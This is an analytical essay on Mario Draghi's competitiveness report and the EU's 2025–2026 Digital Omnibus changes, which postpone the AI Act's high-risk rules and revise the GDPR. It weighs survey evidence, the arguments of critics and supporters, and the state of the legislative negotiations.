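When Draghi published his report, nobody had data on how the AI Act affected companies, so his statements about its effects were predictions. The best available guide to those effects is the GDPR. Small companies face fixed costs for paperwork and legal advice under both laws, which makes the GDPR a reasonable guide to the burden on them. But it is a poor guide to how many companies the Act will affect, because almost every business holds personal data, while most AI software faces few duties under the Act.

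Later studies could not settle whether regulation holds back European AI either. CERRE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung published their analyses before August 2026, the original start date for most rules on high-risk AI. These analyses can identify unclear provisions and likely burdens, but they cannot compare companies before and after the rules that will probably cost the most. For the same reason, they cannot measure the Act's benefits, such as fewer people being wrongly refused a job or a loan.

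### What businesses say

According to Draghi's report, 55% of small and medium-sized companies flagged regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as "their greatest challenge" in 2023. His source is a Commission report on a survey of start-ups and the COVID-19 pandemic. It is safer to read the figure as showing that regulation was the most common complaint among small companies, because each company could probably name several problems, not just its greatest one. Draghi adds that 52% of start-ups named regulation and that even more named access to finance. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the start-ups must have been able to give several answers, and presumably the other companies could too.

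Many companies did complain about regulation, but they could have been thinking of tax forms, employment law or planning permits. The AI Act was not yet law in 2023, so they could not have been describing the cost of complying with it. Start-ups, the group most like young AI companies, complained more about money than about regulation.

The other surveys Draghi cites have the same problem. In a 2023 survey by the European Investment Bank, 61% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment. BusinessEurope, an employers' lobby, found that 83% of the companies it polled saw long and complex permitting as an obstacle to investing in Europe. Draghi also cites the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which put the United States sixth and the EU as a whole level with 39th place. He attributes the American lead to construction permits, property registration and taxes, none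 of which has much to do with AI. The World Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data.

### Supporters and critics

Some supporters treated the report as a verdict on all of Europe's digital laws. Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024) urged other countries to be cautious about copying the GDPR, the AI Act and the two platform laws. Draghi, however, wrote that it was too early to judge the platform laws fully. The AI Act was newer still, so only the GDPR had a long enough record to serve as a warning.

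Silicon Continent makes a better case because it focuses on the GDPR and concedes that consumers like the protection. It proposes lighter rules for start-ups, a single enforcer in Brussels, and looser limits on how much data companies may collect and what they may reuse it for. The evidence on small companies supports lighter rules for start-ups. Looser data limits would probably help AI developers most, but they would also weaken people's control over their data, which is the kind of sacrifice Draghi hopes to avoid.

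Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, rejects the trade-off between regulation and innovation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames Europe's weakness on its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract enough foreign talent. Draghi agrees with much of this, and the timing supports her, since American companies dominated the internet long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. She is probably right about why Europe fell behind, but the GDPR may still have made it harder to catch up. Europe's shortages of capital and talent predate the law, so they do not easily explain why venture deals fell relative to the United States just after it took effect.

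Another objection is that European rules also burden American companies that sell in Europe, so they shouldn't hurt European companies more. Benizri and Fakirova (2024), in *Is Europe About to Slow the Pace on Digital Regulations?*, stress how far these laws reach beyond Europe's borders. The best answer is that an American start-up can grow at home first and hire European lawyers once it is rich, while a European one needs them from the start. This is a good argument for helping small companies comply, but a much weaker one for relaxing the rules for everybody.

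The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, questions the goal of competitiveness. Its *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays published a month after Draghi's report, calls for a policy that serves the public interest and includes chapters on government purchasing and public digital infrastructure. The institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* describes Draghi's concern as the latest instance of a long-standing European worry about falling behind. In the 1970s and 80s Europeans feared Japan as well as the United States, and in 1993 Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, blamed Europe's economic troubles on too little investment in high technology.

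The history is a good reason to temper Draghi's urgency, but it does not show that he is wrong. Delors had a point, because Europe later missed most of the internet boom. Draghi can also reply that public services and welfare states need a growing economy to pay for them.

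## From report to law: Draghi's call for a pause and the EU's changes to its rules

In 2024 Draghi wanted the EU to simplify the AI Act and the GDPR. By September 2025 he wanted it to pause the most demanding part of the AI Act. The EU has since postponed that part to fixed dates and is still negotiating its changes to the GDPR.

### What Draghi asked for in 2025

In the *Financial Times* in February 2025, Draghi argued that Europe's own barriers and regulations did more damage to its growth than any tariffs the United States might impose. He mostly meant obstacles to trade between member states, but he also blamed regulation for holding back digital companies, citing the GDPR's supposed effect on the profits of small technology firms.

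Draghi (2025) made a similar argument that August in *How Do We Change Our Continent's Trajectory?*, a speech in Rimini, Italy. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that European labour productivity would be about 7% higher after seven years if the EU cut its internal barriers to the American level. He did not name the AI Act or the GDPR. On technology, he complained that Europe spreads its money too thinly. American chip factories cost $30–65 billion each, while European projects generally cost $2–3 billion and follow different national priorities.

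He also said that European businesses were adopting advanced digital technologies, including AI, at a rate comparable to that of American businesses. If that is right, EU rules cannot be doing much to stop companies from using AI, though they may still discourage companies from developing it.

A few weeks later, on 16 September 2025, he was much more specific at a Brussels conference held a year after his report (transcript in Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He called the AI Act a "source of uncertainty" but granted that its first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". Most major developers had signed codes of practice, and Commission guidelines had made it clearer who was responsible for what. He was worried about the next stage, the rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, and wanted the EU to pause it "until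 we better understand the drawbacks".

Pausing one stage is much less than repeal. The bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models would have stayed in force, and the high-risk rules would have remained law without a start date. But Draghi gave no end date for the pause, although he closed the same speech by demanding "concrete dates and deliverables" from the EU. His condition for ending the pause is also hard to meet, because nobody can observe the drawbacks of rules that no company has to follow. The Commission could learn something from regulatory sandboxes and companies that comply early, but economists could measure the GDPR's costs only after it applied.

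The smooth start he described is weak evidence of how the high-risk stage would go, because few companies were doing the things the Act bans and the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only six weeks.

Draghi then went beyond a pause, saying that enforcement should "rest on ex post assessment" and judge models by "their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". This could mean only that the authorities would concentrate on products that had already shown a problem, while companies kept all their duties. It could also mean that the EU would drop most of the checks a company must make before it sells a high-risk system, which are the core of the law.

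For hiring software, this would mean that the authorities act once there is evidence of unfair rejections. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked anyone else, so that evidence could take years to appear. Ex post enforcement works better for harms that people notice, such as an injury caused by a machine.

Draghi called for "radical simplification" of the GDPR and the extra rules that member states have added to it, but he did not say which protections he would give up. He argued that AI developers need vast amounts of public web data and that uncertainty over whether they may use it causes costly delays. He repeated the estimate that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%. The only changes under consideration at the time were lighter record-keeping and an extension of small-company exemptions to medium-sized firms.

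European companies had asked for a pause before Draghi did. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, wrote to von der Leyen to request a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to Kroet and Genovese in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*. They wanted time to comply and for the EU to simplify the rules further. Their request had an end date, but it was broader than Draghi's, which covered only the high-risk stage.

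### From the Competitiveness Compass to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission had responded to the 2024 report in January 2025 with a programme called the Competitiveness Compass, which adopted Draghi's three priorities: catching up in innovation, cutting emissions without losing industry, and reducing dependence on other powers. The Commission also promised to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, but it did not propose delaying the AI Act.

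That proposal came on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, which consisted of one bill to amend the AI Act and another covering the GDPR, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying the EU needed to "get rid of regulatory clutter".

Under the Commission's original bill, the high-risk rules would start once companies had the technical standards and other guidance they needed to comply, or on set dates at the latest. This was closer to Draghi's idea of a conditional pause, though his condition was whether the rules did more harm than expected. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and turned those latest dates into deadlines.

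The negotiations stalled in spring 2026, and companies faced the prospect that the high-risk rules would apply that August after all, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, as the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* recounts. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the member states adopted it on 29 June.

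The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline. The effort to reduce uncertainty also created some, because a careful company would have spent much of the previous half-year preparing for rules that the EU was about to postpone.

The main dates changed as follows:

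| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

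The EU did not withdraw any duty that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act. It added bans on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on generating child sexual abuse material. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) notes that the amendment also removed overlapping rules for machinery. Draghi's 2024 report favoured this kind of simplification.

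Draghi therefore got the delay but not the other changes he wanted. The start dates do not depend on what the EU learns about the drawbacks, and the high-risk rules still work mainly through checks before sale. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only delayed the problem. Her criticism is fair if one shares her view of the requirements, but someone who thinks they are sound and that preparation was late would conclude that the law needed more time.

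### How much of this was Draghi's doing?

Late technical standards explain the delay better than Draghi's call for a pause does. The AI Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Standards turn such phrases into procedures that an engineer can follow, and the Act presumes that a company following the official standards meets the requirements they cover. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator.

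The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Europe's standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amending law lists the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would supervise companies.

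The timing also suggests that Draghi's September speech added a respected voice to an effort already under way rather than starting it. The chief executives had written two months earlier, and Virkkunen had already announced a review of the EU's digital laws. The references in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* show that the Commission opened its call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus on 16 September 2025, the day Draghi spoke.

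His 2024 report probably mattered more. In November 2024, two months after he delivered it, EU leaders called for simpler rules. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) traces the whole series of omnibus bills to such calls. The bills also cover farming, chemicals, defence and cars. The report helped make simplification the Commission's general policy, and the AI Act was an obvious candidate for it once the standards were late.

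Some critics blame the United States for the changes. In summer 2025 President Donald Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies, and the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market. According to Agence Europe, Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the AI Act, said of the Digital Omnibus that "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin of these attempts". The lobby group CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Amazon, wanted the Commission to go further.

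American pressure does not explain this delay well, though it may have made the Commission more willing to reopen its digital laws. The EU left in place the duties that burden American AI companies most, those for general-purpose models. It postponed the high-risk rules, which also affect European makers of medical devices, machinery and business software, and European industry had openly asked for that postponement.

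### The GDPR changes

None of the GDPR changes in the Digital Omnibus had become law by early December 2026. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, agreed its position only on 21 October. The table compares that position with the Commission's proposals that matter most for AI.

| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Member states' position, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of personal data | Dropped |
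| Recognise "legitimate interest" as a legal ground for developing and using AI | Kept, with references to existing rights and safeguards |
| Allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI | Kept, with added safeguards |

The definition of personal data determines whether the GDPR applies. For example, a hospital might replace its patients' names with codes and send the records to an AI company that does not have the key. Under the Commission's proposal, the records might no longer count as personal data for the company, so it could train on them without following the GDPR.

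Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that the proposed change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states deleted it in their first compromise in early 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* prematurely treated the deletion as the end of the reform.

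The member states then changed their minds on AI training. In April 2026 they opposed the new clause on legitimate interest, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. In June, Germany and seven other countries got a decision on the whole bill postponed, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by AAVIT, a Czech trade association that welcomed the postponement. The clause had been restored by October.

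This clause comes closest to what Draghi asked for, because it would give AI developers more certainty about the legal ground they already tend to rely on. The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* that the new text would decide in advance that companies' interests outweigh people's rights, even for chats and posts written decades ago. The text mentions people's right to object, but noyb points out that they already have this right.

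noyb writes as a campaigner, and calling the clause a "digital expropriation" is a stretch while people can still object. Its economic argument is better. Google and Meta have collected user data for decades, and most European companies have neither that data nor the money to compete. A European developer that trains on public web pages would gain some legal certainty, but its largest American rivals would gain the same certainty and could apply it to far more data. If the aim is to help Europe catch up, this is a badly targeted way to do it.

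Some people who want simpler rules dislike the drafting too. White cites Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training "create more issues than they simplify".

The member states' other proposals are modest. They would define scientific research more clearly, reduce the number of cookie banners and help organisations deal with excessive requests from individuals, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). None of them would remove the national additions to the GDPR that Draghi also complained about, which is not surprising, since the governments that would have to agree to remove them are the ones that made them.

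Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position. In December 2026 its internal talks were on hold because of divisions within the centre-right EPP, the largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv.

### The case against delay

In July 2025, more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposed any delay to the AI Act. They warned against using simplification to deregulate without "credible evidence that this would be necessary or effective". They were right that this evidence was missing, but there was also no evidence of the high-risk rules' benefits, so their objection does not show whether the rules are worth having.

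A more concrete objection is that waiting harms some people. If biased software rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight will not yet protect that applicant. The GDPR already gives people some rights against fully automated decisions, but it does not require developers to check their software for bias before selling it.

Many legislators also objected. The Social Democrats, the Greens, members of The Left and five members of the liberal Renew group, including its chair, criticised a draft of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*. At a committee hearing in January 2026, members asked whether the package would bring any legal certainty and how far American technology companies had shaped it, Andrews reported in *European Parliament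 LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. The Social Democrat Birgit Sippel objected to letting AI companies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, according to heise's *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*.

Supporters mostly replied, as Eva Maydell of the EPP Group did, that money companies spend on box-ticking can't be spent on innovation. That argument applies to any rule, including those worth keeping. The European Commission's stronger argument was that the new dates would help ensure that standards and other support were ready before companies had to comply. Most of the Parliament evidently accepted this, because fewer than one in ten of the members voting in June 2026 opposed the final text, though more than a quarter abstained.

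The delay will work only if the standards are published in time. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on how AI providers should manage quality, and were still developing the others. Simplifying the rules cannot solve this by itself. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the same good argument for another postponement in 2027, and those that prepared on time will have wasted their effort twice.

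### Counting what the EU has carried out

The European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, tracks how much of Draghi's 2024 report the EU has implemented. It splits the report into 383 recommendations, rather than the usual 170 or so, and classifies each as fully implemented, partly implemented, in progress or not implemented. In September 2025 it found that the EU had fully implemented about 11% and partly implemented another 20%.

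The share is low partly because EU laws take years to pass, and a bill still under negotiation does not count as done. The tracker also gives a small procedural change the same weight as joint European borrowing, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much of the report's economic benefit Europe has secured. The EU's delay of the high-risk rules does not count towards the share, because Draghi first called for a pause a year after the report.

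Businesses' complaints are broadly consistent with the tracker's figures. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies Politico interviewed in 2026 found the simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated. A representative of the chemicals company INEOS told Politico that the EU was "hardwired" to create rules and poor at removing them.
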